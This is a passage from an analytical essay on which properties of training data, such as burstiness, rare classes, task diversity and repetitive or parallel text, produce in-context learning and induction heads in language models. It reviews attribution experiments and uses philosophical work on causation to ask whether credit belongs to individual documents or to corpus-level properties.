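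The hybrid competes with true in-context learning but also helped it emerge, because the two use nearly the same second layer. As one replaced the other, that layer barely changed, while the first layer did. The researchers then trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve. It learned much more slowly than a network whose data allowed either solution, but it learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had already learned the hybrid.

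This is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Reddy's account, in which memorising and copying develop in largely separate parts of the network and interact only through the loss. The two accounts are based on different networks, so each may be right about its own. Under either account, the data that support memorising can affect whether a model learns to copy.

Singh and colleagues also got in-context learning to last by making the matching image in the context identical to the query, while keeping 20 images per class. In-context learning persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one. Chan and colleagues' finding about variation therefore needs refining. Variation across the training set slows memorising and helps in-context learning appear, but differences between the query and its match in the prompt can make in-context learning fade.

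Training settings also affect the fading. In the 2023 experiments, a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, such a penalty caused the fading when it was stronger on the attention part than on the part that memorised.

### From rare classes to many tasks

More recent work often varies the number and range of tasks instead of classes. A task might be a linear function the model must work out from a few example points in its prompt. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), earlier research on the simplest case had found that a model memorises its training tasks if their diversity is below a critical level, but can learn new tasks from the prompt if it is above that level. The paper found that this threshold remains when training tasks have more structure.

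The same pattern may help explain fading. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), when there are few tasks, the loss on new data rises during training even as the training loss falls. With enough tasks, both losses fall steadily.

The number of tasks is only one kind of diversity, and Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured another in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* At low diversity, their transformers could learn a new task from the prompt only if it came from the same range as the training tasks. At higher diversity, they could learn any task of that type. Goddard and colleagues also mapped how this kind of diversity interacts with the number of tasks, so describing data only as "more diverse" is incomplete, as it is with "more bursty".

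In-context learning also involves more than one mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Depending on the conditions, the networks either memorised the training sources or generalised to new ones, and they relied either on how often single symbols occurred or on how often one followed another. Different circuits did these computations, and the diversity of the data helped determine which circuits formed.

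Chan and colleagues' main findings have held up well in synthetic data. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes the evidence that in-context learning emerges best with many rare tokens, high burstiness and high variation within classes. Without these properties, it appears after much more training or not at all. That it may appear late weakens the claim that a model needs these properties, since one that looks necessary after 500,000 steps may only speed up learning.

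### Does the same hold for natural text?

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often an item recurs from how reliably the same thing follows it. Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences raise both at once, because a class that recurs in a sequence always has the same label there. In prose, a word can recur often without the same word following it each time. In the newspaper article about the failed bridge, the name Halvorsen appears nine times, but "said", "designed" and "denied" may follow it, so copying the word that came after the last mention would usually be wrong. Copying would be right far more often in an article that kept repeating "Halvorsen Bridge", even though the name is equally bursty in both.

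It's also unclear what corresponds to a class in natural text. It could be a word, a name, a phrase or a whole type of problem, and these have different frequencies. In 2023, Singh and colleagues made the task somewhat closer to language by replacing the characters with word representations from the LLaMA language models. In-context learning still faded wherever it appeared, and it faded sooner. But the task was still to attach a fixed label to each item, and there were far fewer items than in a language model's training data.

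These tests also measure a narrow ability. A model can pass by finding a matching character and copying its label. Copying isn't enough to continue "mib, mibak; tove, tovak; ferl" with "ferlak", because "ferl" matches none of the examples. Induction heads may be a step towards applying a pattern to a new word, as Reddy suggests, but burstiness could help a model to copy without helping it much with this harder task. Chan and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for models that predict every next token, in text where a word's meaning depends on its context.

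## What happened when real pretraining text was changed?

Researchers can't control burstiness in ordinary text as exactly as Chan and colleagues did with handwritten characters, but they can train language models on different parts of a real corpus. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022) did this with Korean text in *On the Effect of Pretraining Corpora on In-context Learning*. They found two sources that gave models little ability to learn from a prompt when used alone, but a good deal when combined.

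Their models had 1.3 billion parameters and the design of HyperCLOVA, a Korean counterpart of GPT-3 from the web company Naver. One source, KiN, was a question-and-answer site with 27 billion tokens of text. Another, Ency, was a collection of encyclopedias, including the Korean Wikipedia, with only 1.7 billion. Shin and colleagues put solved examples in each prompt and tested the models on new cases:

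| Task and measure | KiN | Ency | KiN and Ency | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (exact match) | 4.85 | 0.71 | 42.09 | 56.17 |
| News topics (F1) | 9.23 | 27.99 | 42.84 | 59.57 |
| Korean to English (BLEU) | 6.81 | 0.58 | 8.99 | 6.15 |
| English to Korean (BLEU) | 18.16 | 0.69 | 23.12 | 23.36 |
| Film reviews (accuracy) | 54.73 | 53.81 | 59.17 | 84.59 |

All the scores run from 0 to 100. F1 accounts for both missed and wrong answers, and BLEU measures a translation's overlap with a reference translation.

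The reading test shows the interaction most clearly. The prompt contained a passage, four solved questions about it, and a fifth for the model to answer. Adding Ency to KiN increased the amount of pretraining text by about 6% and raised the score almost ninefold. The gain on film reviews is much less certain, because guessing would score about 50% and the mixed model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across choices of prompt examples.

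### Three ways to credit KiN and Ency

For reading comprehension, the credit due to each source depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | KiN | Ency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the source from the pair | 41.4 | 37.2 | 78.6 |
| Add the source to nothing | 4.9 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Split the interaction equally (Shapley value) | 23.1 | 19.0 | 42.1 |

The interaction is 42.09 − 4.85 − 0.71, or about 36.5 points, which is most of the mixed model's score. Measuring each source's contribution by removing it counts the interaction twice, while measuring it by adding the source alone leaves the interaction out. The Shapley value splits it equally between the two sources.

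The last two rows assume that a model trained on neither source would score 0. Shin and colleagues didn't train one, but 0 is a safe guess here because an untrained network would almost never produce the exact answer. For film reviews, we can't tell whether the two sources helped or hindered each other, because the sign of the interaction depends on the missing score. The interaction is 59.17 − 54.73 − 53.81 plus that score, so it is 0.6 points if the score is 50% and −0.4 if it is 49%. On news topics, the interaction is positive whatever the missing score is, but its size is uncertain. It is 5.6 points if the missing score is 0 and 13.9 if it is 8.26, the score for always naming the most common topic.

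"Neither source" could also mean the rest of the corpus without KiN and Ency. The closest test is a model trained on blogs, comments and a collection of public datasets called Modu. It scored 54.94 on reading comprehension, about one point below the model trained on the whole corpus. Other text can apparently substitute for both KiN and Ency, so removing them from the full corpus might lower the score very little. That would be a third estimate of how much they matter, after the 41 and 37 points they add when each is combined only with the other.

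Two details make the exact numbers less certain. The Ency model began to overfit, so Shin and colleagues used its weights after 12,000 training steps instead of 72,000, which means that it and the mixed model also differ in length of training. The reported reading scores without solved examples are almost the same as the few-shot scores for every model except Ency, which scores 14.01 without examples and 0.71 with them. If 14.01 is also the correct few-shot score, the interaction falls from 36.5 to 23.2 points, which is still large.

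The interaction also depends on how developers use the models. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned them on labelled news headlines, and the F1 score was 84.46 for KiN, 82.37 for Ency and 84.00 for both. Removing KiN from the pair would lower the score by less than two points, and removing Ency would not lower it. Either source was therefore enough when the model could learn by changing its weights, although the two complemented each other when it had to learn from its prompt.

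### A source that helps one partner and not another

Combining two weak sources doesn't always work. Cafe, a collection of posts from online communities, scored 3.12 on reading comprehension, and News, a collection of articles, scored 0.14. Together they reached only 8.95, although the mixed model trained on 150 billion tokens of text, about five times as much as KiN and Ency contain. (An appendix gives 22.86, which must be a misprint because it is higher than the model's F1 score of 22.72 on the same questions. An exact match always earns full marks on F1.)

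Cafe was much more useful in combination with KiN:

| Cafe added to | Reading comprehension | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| KiN | from 4.85 to 38.45 | from 9.23 to 56.96 |
| News | from 0.14 to 8.95 | from 14.36 to 8.19 |

The fall on news topics is hard to be sure of, because at about 6 points it is only slightly larger than the mixed model's standard deviation of 5.3 across different choices of prompt examples. The contrast with KiN is much clearer. Adding Cafe to KiN raises scores on news topics by about 48 points, while adding it to News does not improve them.

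The subject of a pretraining source does not always predict which tasks it will help. When Shin and colleagues added News to KiN and Ency, the score for sorting news headlines fell from 42.84 to 27.54, while accuracy on film reviews rose from 59.17% to 75.96%.

Shin and colleagues suggest that a model learns to use its prompt by practising many kinds of prediction, and that a mixture of sources gives it more kinds to practise. This fits the result for Modu, which combines news, books, speech and messages. A model trained on Modu alone, with 5.9 billion tokens, scored 30.20 on reading comprehension, far more than models trained on the much larger Cafe or News. But the sources differ in many other ways that could explain the result, and they didn't test the effect of variety separately.

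Documents within a single source also interact, so the value of adding more blog posts depends on how many the developer already has. A model trained on 27 billion tokens of blog text scored 10.91 on reading comprehension. With 54 billion tokens the score was 49.13, and with 150 billion it was 50.74. The second 27 billion tokens added 38 points, and the next 96 billion added fewer than two. All three models trained for the same number of steps, so the smallest set was repeated more often, which may explain part of the difference.

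### Tracing one attention head to its training data

Shin and colleagues could credit a whole website but not any particular page on it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, scored individual training samples. Their target was the copying that induction heads do, which is narrower than a test score.

Chen, Luo and Pan used an influence function, with a measure of copying in place of the usual test loss. They made up sequences in which a random token B follows a random token A and A later appears again, then recorded the log-probability that the model gives to B as the next token. Call the average of these log-probabilities f. The score of a training sample z is

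−∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(z),

where the gradients and the Hessian H cover only the weights of one induction head. A positive score means that giving the sample more weight in training should make this head copy better. The score leaves out indirect effects. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token, and a sample that strengthens the earlier head gets no credit for doing so.

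They applied the method to the four smallest Pythia models, which have 14 million to 160 million parameters. Scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scored every sample from the part of training in which the head forms. For the smallest model, they scored 1,024,000 samples and selected the 100,000 with the highest scores.

Chen, Luo and Pan then retrained the models with the same settings, data order and random seed. In one version, they blocked the selected samples from changing the weights. In another, they inserted extra copies of those samples. The deletions covered about 10% of the scored samples and the duplications between 10% and 12%.

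Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting the same number of random samples had almost no effect, and inserting random samples had less effect than inserting the selected ones. These controls rule out the amount of training text as the cause of the change.

Chen, Luo and Pan conclude that the deleted samples are necessary for the heads to develop. But they also report that models with and without those samples eventually reached similar scores, so the samples can't be necessary in the ordinary sense. The conference's plain-language summary of *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is more accurate, since it claims control only over how fast such circuits emerge. A researcher who compared the models early in training would give these samples a lot of credit for the heads, but would give them very little by the end.

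Deletion also made the models worse on a measure of in-context learning, and duplication made them better. The measure is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so it is more negative when earlier text helps the model more. Chen, Luo and Pan take these changes as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but allow that there may be hidden confounders.

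The experiment shows that the samples affected both the heads and the models' use of context. It is weaker evidence that the heads caused the change in context use, because the same text could have improved another part of the network that also uses context. The measure is also broader than learning a task from examples. A model can predict the 500th token better because the preceding text indicates the topic, even if it cannot continue "mib, mibak; tove, tovak; ferl".

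### Would other documents have done as well?

The samples with the highest scores were often highly repetitive. They included XML files (which label data with repeated tags), articles in LaTeX (a typesetting language for mathematics), program code and database rows. One was a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Such text plausibly teaches copying, since the best prediction is often whatever followed the same text earlier.

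For larger language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the top samples included alphabetical word lists, episode titles and tables of monthly figures. Chen, Luo and Pan suggest that larger models respond to more abstract kinds of repetition. They lacked the resources to retrain these models, so they didn't test whether deleting the samples would have the same effect.

In the smallest model, the top 10% of the samples with positive scores accounted for up to half of the total positive influence on the induction heads. This doesn't establish that the heads depended on those particular samples, because others might have had the same effect in their place. To test that, a researcher has to replace the high-scoring samples with others.

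In the smallest model, Chen, Luo and Pan replaced the high-scoring samples in a stretch of 100 training steps with high-scoring samples from an earlier stretch, a slightly earlier one or a much later one. All three sets worked and did better than random replacements by more than three standard errors. The induction head still developed noticeably when they blocked a random 95% of the samples in the period. High-scoring samples were also spread evenly through the part of training they examined, so no special batch of text set off the sudden rise in copying.

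This is good evidence that the head didn't depend on particular documents. It is weaker evidence about what the replacements had in common, because Chen, Luo and Pan chose them with the same influence score as the originals. Any feature that raises the score could be responsible, including one that nobody has noticed.

Their experiment with artificial text comes closer to testing the structure itself. They took the 2,000 highest-scoring samples for the smallest model and had another language model extract templates, ignoring the subject matter. This gave about 900 distinct patterns, and the language model then wrote programs to generate new text from them. Adding the generated text during training raised the induction score of all four models:

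| Model size | Without added text | With generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

None of this text was in the original corpus, so the improvement can't depend on what any original document was about. Patterns from the smallest model worked better for the largest model than patterns from the largest model's own high-scoring samples, which raised its score only to 0.521.

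Something besides structure probably matters too. Generated text worked better than natural high-scoring text when the researchers added 50,000 samples or fewer to the smallest model's training, but worse when they added 100,000. Chen, Luo and Pan attribute the reversal to the limited number of templates, which would make the generated text more redundant as more of it was added.

### Adding a little text to a finished model

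An earlier study, *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023), looked for the text that supports in-context learning without tracking a particular part of the network. It started from OPT-6.7B, a trained language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers searched 2.5 million blocks of the model's pretraining text, about 3% of the total, for blocks that would push the weights in much the same direction as training on prompts with solved examples would.

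They selected at most 2,000 blocks for each of six tasks and briefly continued training the model on them. As a control, they did the same with equally many random blocks, using five random seeds. The model then had these accuracies on the task that had guided the selection:

| Task | Selected text | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| Spam detection | 64.69 | 46.55 |
| Film reviews | 83.15 | 75.87 |
| Story endings | 67.47 | 65.25 |
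| News topics | 75.40 | 73.77 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 66.66 | 66.00 |
| Answers about tweets | 61.31 | 61.33 |

The selected text clearly helped on four of the six tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, it brought little or no improvement on most of them, so the gain seems to come from the model using the prompt better. The table probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because Han and colleagues tried up to five selection rounds and reported the best result.

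Han and colleagues identified specific blocks of text but didn't show that the model needed them, because they never removed those blocks from pretraining or replaced them with similar ones. They also scored the blocks in groups of four to save computing, so the three blocks processed with a useful one got the same score. They measured which text would improve the finished model, which may differ from the text that first gave it the ability. As they point out, some text that no longer helps may have been useful earlier in training.

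### Breaking the patterns inside documents

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, left every document in place and changed individual tokens. They studied pairs of phrases that follow a similar template in the same stretch of text. In one of their examples, a medical report mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". A model can use the parallel to predict a year after the second "in", much as it would use a solved example in a prompt.

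To find such pairs, they took a trained model, trained it for one more step on the last word of the first phrase, and measured the change in the log-probability of the last word of the second phrase. A large increase suggested that the two phrases were examples of the same small task. This resembles TracIn's ideal version, except that both examples come from the same document. To reduce computation, they took each step on a batch of earlier phrases, so the method identified a stretch of text that matched the second phrase but not the exact phrase within that stretch.

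They replaced the last token of the second phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on the altered text. These models were 51% less accurate on in-context tasks than models that continued training on clean text. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered accuracy by only 2%. These are relative changes, so a model that scored 60% on clean text would fall to about 29% in the first case and 59% in the second. The tasks included turning "fly" into "flew", which is closer to the invented ending "ferlak" than simple copying is.

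The effect persisted when Chen, Zhao and colleagues excluded exact repetitions of word sequences. Repetition like that in XML files is therefore unlikely to be the only source of in-context learning. The paired phrases were also 343 tokens apart on average, so the model had to use text from well before the word it was predicting.

This experiment credits a kind of relationship between phrases. It doesn't score individual documents, and a medical report and a football report could supply the relationship equally well. The 51% isn't the share of in-context learning that came from parallel structures, and it may overstate what would happen if a corpus simply lacked them. Putting a random word where the pattern predicts a year teaches the model that the pattern is unreliable. Chen, Zhao and colleagues intended this, because their models already had some in-context learning from earlier training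 and had to unlearn it. A model trained from scratch on text with few parallel phrases would get less practice with the pattern but no evidence against it.

### What else changes when researchers select by structure?

Repetitive documents differ from other documents in more than their repetition. Deleting XML files also removes computer vocabulary, long identifiers and unusually predictable text. If induction heads then form more slowly, any of these changes could be the reason. Deleting random documents for comparison doesn't identify which one, because random documents are mostly ordinary prose.

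Chen, Luo and Pan therefore added a stricter control for the smallest model. They inserted text that matched the high-scoring samples in two-token and three-token sequences, subject area and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The high-scoring samples still had the strongest effect. This rules out the simplest explanations, but the two sets could still differ in other ways, such as the distance between repetitions.

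Han and colleagues compared their selected blocks with random ones. The selected text was no closer in subject to the tasks, which makes it unlikely that the model had just picked up relevant facts. It contained more rare tokens, in line with Chan and colleagues' finding that rare classes favour in-context learning. Distant context also helped prediction less than in the random blocks. Han and colleagues suggest that such text forces a model to work out which parts of a long context are relevant. They describe these comparisons as correlational, and they didn't test whether choosing text for its rare tokens alone would have the same benefit.

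Han and colleagues' result looks inconsistent with the one for induction heads. Earlier text in a repetitive XML file should make the rest much easier to predict, yet their supportive text was harder than average to predict from its context. The difference may come from when the researchers measured influence. Chen, Luo and Pan studied small models that were just learning to copy, while OPT-6.7B had finished training and probably already copied well. Lee and colleagues found that the same example can help at one stage of learning and hurt at another, so XML could plausibly help a new model and do little for a finished one. The Chen and Han studies also used different models and measures, and nobody has yet run both selections on the same model at both stages.

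A cleaner test of repetition would exchange lines between the files in a large set of XML files, so that the whole set contained exactly the same lines but each file repeated itself much less. Training one model on the original files and another on the rearranged ones would hold vocabulary, subject matter and the amount of text constant. The rearranged files would also be less coherent, so the test would need a control set with the same number of exchanges, made only between files that share the same repeated tags.

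## Do documents and corpus-level properties compete for credit?

Swapping lines between XML files would remove much of their repetition by changing almost every file. If a model trained on the changed files learned less from its prompts, "lost repetition" and "lost files" would describe the same change, so it would make no sense to ask how much each contributed to the decline.

The comparison with heritability fails here. A grower can plant any strain of corn in any soil, so genes and environment can vary separately even when their effects interact. But the documents and their arrangement determine how bursty a corpus is, so nobody can change its burstiness without changing or moving documents.

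*Downward Causation and Levels*, by the philosopher James Woodward, proposes a test for whether two variables are distinct enough for one to cause the other. It must be possible to set each variable to any of its values, whatever the value of the other. A combination counts as impossible mainly when logic, mathematics or meaning rules it out, not when it is merely impractical. In an example adapted from David Lewis, saying hello and saying hello loudly fail the test, so neither can cause the other. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello.

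A property of a whole can affect the whole's parts, so the problem isn't simply that documents are parts of a corpus. Woodward points out that the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the ion channels that are part of the membrane. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley confirmed this with a voltage clamp, a device that held the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did. An engineer couldn't similarly hold a corpus's burstiness at 90% while filling the corpus with any documents she liked.

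Burstiness and a model's accuracy do pass Woodward's test, and so do the documents and the accuracy. Burstiness and the documents can therefore both be causes of in-context learning, but they can't be separate causes with separate shares. Giving 60% of the credit to the documents and 40% to their burstiness would count the same thing twice, because burstiness is a property of the documents.

### Nine tokens in three documents

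Four tiny corpora show what experiments can separate. Each contains three documents of three tokens:

| Tokens | Clustered | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | AAA, BBB, CCC | ABC, ABC, ABC |
| D, E and F | DDD, EEE, FFF | DEF, DEF, DEF |

Every token appears three times in its corpus, so two tokens picked from the whole corpus match in 9 of the 36 possible pairs, or 25%. Two tokens picked from the same document always match in the clustered corpora and never match in the others. The corpora in each row therefore have the same frequencies but different burstiness.

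An experimenter can rearrange the corpus AAA, BBB, CCC into ABC, ABC, ABC, which keeps the tokens but removes the burstiness. She can also replace the tokens to get DDD, EEE, FFF, which keeps the burstiness. Suppose she trains a model on each corpus and tests whether it can learn from prompts that contain new symbols.

If only rearrangement lowers the score, the arrangement matters and the choice between these two sets of tokens doesn't. If only substitution lowers it, the ability depends on something about A, B and C. If both lower it, she needs the fourth corpus to find out whether tokens and arrangement interact. If neither does, the ability may still depend on something all four corpora share, such as the number of times each token appears.

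With tokens as the unit, the comparison with genes and environment works again, because she can combine either set of tokens with either arrangement. But it works only over a limited range, since a corpus of nine different tokens can't be clustered and a corpus of nine As is always clustered.

When documents are the unit, rearrangement no longer keeps one cause fixed. It removes the documents AAA, BBB and CCC along with the burstiness, so a fall in the score is equally good evidence that the model needed those documents and that it needed burstiness. Substitution is more informative because it replaces every document but preserves burstiness. If the score stays the same, the model didn't need the original documents. If the score falls, they had some useful feature besides their burstiness.

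Developers can sometimes change burstiness without altering any document, because they often join short documents end to end to fill a model's context. Suppose a corpus consists of ABC, ABC, DEF and DEF, and each context holds two documents. Pairing identical documents gives ABCABC and DEFDEF, where every token recurs. Pairing different documents gives two contexts of ABCDEF, and no token recurs within either one. Rearranging documents this way tests the effect of grouping, but it can't change repetition inside a document.

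Rearranging a corpus can also change more than its burstiness. In ABC, ABC, ABC, the token B always follows A, so a model can memorise the order. The tokens in ABC, ACB, BAC are just as spread out, but their order is less predictable. If models trained on these two corpora scored differently, the effect of low burstiness on the score would depend on the order of the tokens.

Woodward calls a change of this kind ambiguous. He accepts a higher-level variable as a cause only if all, or almost all, ways of producing a given value have the same effect. The temperature of a gas usually meets this condition, because countless arrangements of molecules at one temperature produce the same pressure in a given container. It is less clear that burstiness meets it, since Chan and colleagues changed only the share of bursty sequences and acknowledge that there are many other ways to produce or measure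 burstiness.

### One document in a million

Even if burstiness has a large effect on in-context learning, removing one bursty document may have no detectable effect. In a corpus of a million documents, half of them bursty, replacing one bursty document with a non-bursty one lowers the bursty share from 50% to 49.9999%.

Suppose also that accuracy on an in-context test rises linearly from 50% when no documents are bursty to 90% when all are. The replacement then lowers accuracy by 0.00004 percentage points. If accuracy varies across training seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the engineer would need about five billion training runs with each corpus for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Using the same seed for both versions could reduce the noise, but only if the two runs stay close, and small differences can grow during training.

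The document still affects accuracy. If the engineer goes on to replace all 500,000 bursty documents, accuracy falls from 70% to 50%. This 20-point fall is the sum of 500,000 steps, so the steps can't all be zero. The effect of one document can be too small to measure, just as removing one brick from a lorry won't register on a weighbridge that reads to the nearest 20 kg.

The effect of a single document can also be exactly zero, as it was for two copies of a phrasebook. If a corpus has 500,000 bursty documents, and accuracy is 90% with at least 300,000 of them and 50% with fewer, replacing any one has no effect, but replacing 200,001 removes the ability. In Sober's terms, a document may have contributed to the ability without making a difference to it.

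In both cases, a researcher who tests only single documents could conclude that the ability doesn't come from the data. She would have to replace large groups of documents to find the effect.

### Should the documents stay fixed during the test?

A defender of document-level credit could object that burstiness seems redundant as a cause, because the documents and the training procedure are enough to produce the final weights. Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, and Jaegwon Kim made it famous in the debate about minds. If a brain state is enough to make someone wince, it seems that the pain that depends on that state can't also be a cause of the wince.

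One reply is that an effect can have two sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a victim at once. Michael Baumgartner explains that defenders of the exclusion argument don't accept this because causes like the two bullets work along independent paths, while a property and the physical state it depends on do not.

In 2007, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober answered the argument by looking at how scientists test for causes. To find out whether X affects Y, a scientist changes X while holding fixed anything else that could affect both. She shouldn't also hold fixed the lower-level state that makes X what it is, because then X can't change. An engineer who keeps every document in place can't vary burstiness, so she hasn't shown that burstiness has no effect. *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), also by Woodward, traces the standard exclusion arguments to mistakes about what to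 hold fixed.

The engineer should still control for vocabulary, subject matter and the amount of text, because these alone don't determine how bursty a corpus is.

Philosophers still disagree about the general argument. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, sides with Kim on one of its principles. Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, present what they consider the argument's strongest version within a theory like Woodward's and then propose a way to overcome it.

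For training data, though, the argument would rule out the influence of documents as well as burstiness, because a document's tokens and their order determine what the document is and are enough to produce its effect on the weights. An engineer could then credit only individual tokens.

### Choosing a cause that fits its effect

Even if documents and corpus-level properties are both causes, the question of which to cite remains. Stephen Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for the effect and no more. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. The proportional cause is that the target is red, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target but not at a blue one, which makes "scarlet" too specific and "coloured" too general.

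Naming the XML files that helped a model learn to copy may be too specific, like naming "scarlet" when any red would have had the same effect. If any text with the same kind of repetition would have worked, the repetition is the better answer. But "burstiness" may be too general, like "coloured", if a repeated word helps only when the same word follows it each time. Chen, Luo and Pan's replacement experiments suggest that the original samples are too specific an answer, but they don't show how general the right answer is.

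*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) questions whether Yablo's account applies to minds. One of its objections, that a specific property such as scarlet must fall under only one general property of this kind, also matters for text. A corpus can be bursty, mostly English and full of rare names at once, so an engineer can't tell from the corpus alone which of these properties fits the effect, and has to vary them separately.

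Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, raises two further objections, which Woodward (2018) answers in *Explanatory autonomy*. The first concerns a comparison of only two colours, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the comparison seems to fit the effect perfectly, although it omits every other shade. Woodward accepts that this defeats his earlier definition. He now proposes that, among the explanations we can actually give, we prefer the one that more fully shows what the effect depends on.

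An experiment with only two corpora, such as XML files and novels, has the same weakness. Testing more corpora would reveal more of the pattern, much as testing the pigeon on more shades would show that it responds to red.

Franklin-Hall also objects that the search for a complete cause leads to long, uninformative lists. Suppose the pigeon also pecks if someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain. "A red target, tickling or stimulation" then covers more cases than "a red target", but tells us little about why the pigeon pecked. Woodward replies that the three are separate variables, because an experimenter can change any of them without changing the others. Combining them hides useful facts, such as that a blindfold would block the effect of the target but not of the tickling.

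Similarly, an engineer shouldn't combine burstiness and the number of classes into a single property called "data that favour in-context learning". The combined property would always seem to explain the ability, but it would hide the finding that a model needs both.

Woodward considers a general description good enough if, once the property it describes is fixed, the remaining details make no difference. Woodward doesn't claim that a general description is always better, since a complete list of shades, with the pigeon's response to each, gives as much information as "it pecks at red". To test whether a few corpus-level properties are enough to explain a model's accuracy, we can hold them constant and change the documents in many ways. If accuracy stays the same, they are enough.

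The answer depends on the ability. Corpus-level properties such as burstiness and the number of classes might explain how well a model learns invented labels, but they couldn't explain why it knows that Lima is the capital of Peru, where it matters whether the training documents include that fact.

### Do only documents act on the weights?

The case for crediting documents doesn't depend on the exclusion argument. Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, describes an influential argument for lower-level explanations that Sober gave in 1999. When scientists want to know why smoking causes cancer, they look for the carcinogens in the smoke, because those cause the cancer. Sober accepts that smoking also explains the cancer, and says that the choice of level is partly a matter of taste. But he thinks that adding lower-level detail never makes an explanation worse,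 while higher-level detail is rarely relevant to lower-level events.

Training seems to fit this picture well. The algorithm never calculates the burstiness of the corpus, and documents it hasn't yet reached don't affect the current step.

This is correct about each step, but burstiness can still affect the update. In AAA, the algorithm processes the repetition itself. The rarity of A elsewhere also has an effect, because the model has had few chances to memorise A and its current weights reflect this. A single update can therefore depend on both repetition and rarity.

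Ross objects that Sober's argument concerns single cases, such as one person's cancer. Scientists often want to explain a whole class of cases, and then a cause that controls more of them is objectively better. The same distinction applies to models. The full sequence of documents may best explain why one model learned to copy at step 4,000, but it can't explain why models trained on entirely different bursty corpora also learn to copy, because those models have no documents in common.

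Oftedal uses another distinction, adapted from the philosopher Fred Dretske, to interpret the dispute over heritability. When someone presses a key and the cursor moves, the keypress is the triggering cause. The wiring and software that give the key this effect are structuring causes. Oftedal treats the genetic differences in a heritability study as triggering causes, and the range of environments and the pathways of development as structuring causes. Sesardic concentrates on the triggering causes in fixed conditions, while Lewontin emphasises that the conditions can change.

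In training, a document can be the trigger for a weight update. The model's existing weights are a structuring cause, because they help determine what the update does. Earlier documents produced those weights, so a document can be a trigger at one step and part of the structure at later ones. When a user asks the finished model to complete "ferl", the prompt is the trigger, and all of training is part of the structure.

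Whether a cause counts as a trigger therefore depends on the event and on what the investigator treats as normal background. The distinction helps explain why one researcher names a document and another names a property of the corpus, but it doesn't give either one a larger share of the credit.

### Which level suits which purpose?

Corpus-level properties usually explain in-context learning across many models better than individual documents do, provided that different ways of producing those properties have similar effects. To explain the history of one model, researchers need the documents, their order and the random seed. These details matter most near a threshold, where two runs on the same corpus can end with different abilities.

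Properties are also more useful for designing a corpus. A developer deciding whether to buy a new archive has no document scores from training on it, but she can measure how often rare names recur in its articles. She should still train a small model on the archive combined with her existing data, because Shin and colleagues' results with Korean text show that a source can help a great deal when combined with one corpus and very little when combined with another.

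If the aim is to remove harmful text, the right level depends on the harm. A private medical record must be deleted even if no test score changes as a result. To remove a dangerous ability, the developer should retrain without the whole group of documents that could teach it, not just those with the highest individual scores. Reducing burstiness throughout the corpus would be a poor remedy because it could also weaken the model's ability to learn harmless tasks from its prompt.

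Payment has to go to people who supply documents, because nobody supplies the burstiness of a whole corpus. If a buyer paid only for detectable individual effects, a million owners could get nothing, even if their documents together produced the entire ability. The buyer could instead pay by the document and offer more for articles in which rare names recur. But a buyer who also paid separately for the burstiness of the corpus would be paying the same owners twice for the same text.
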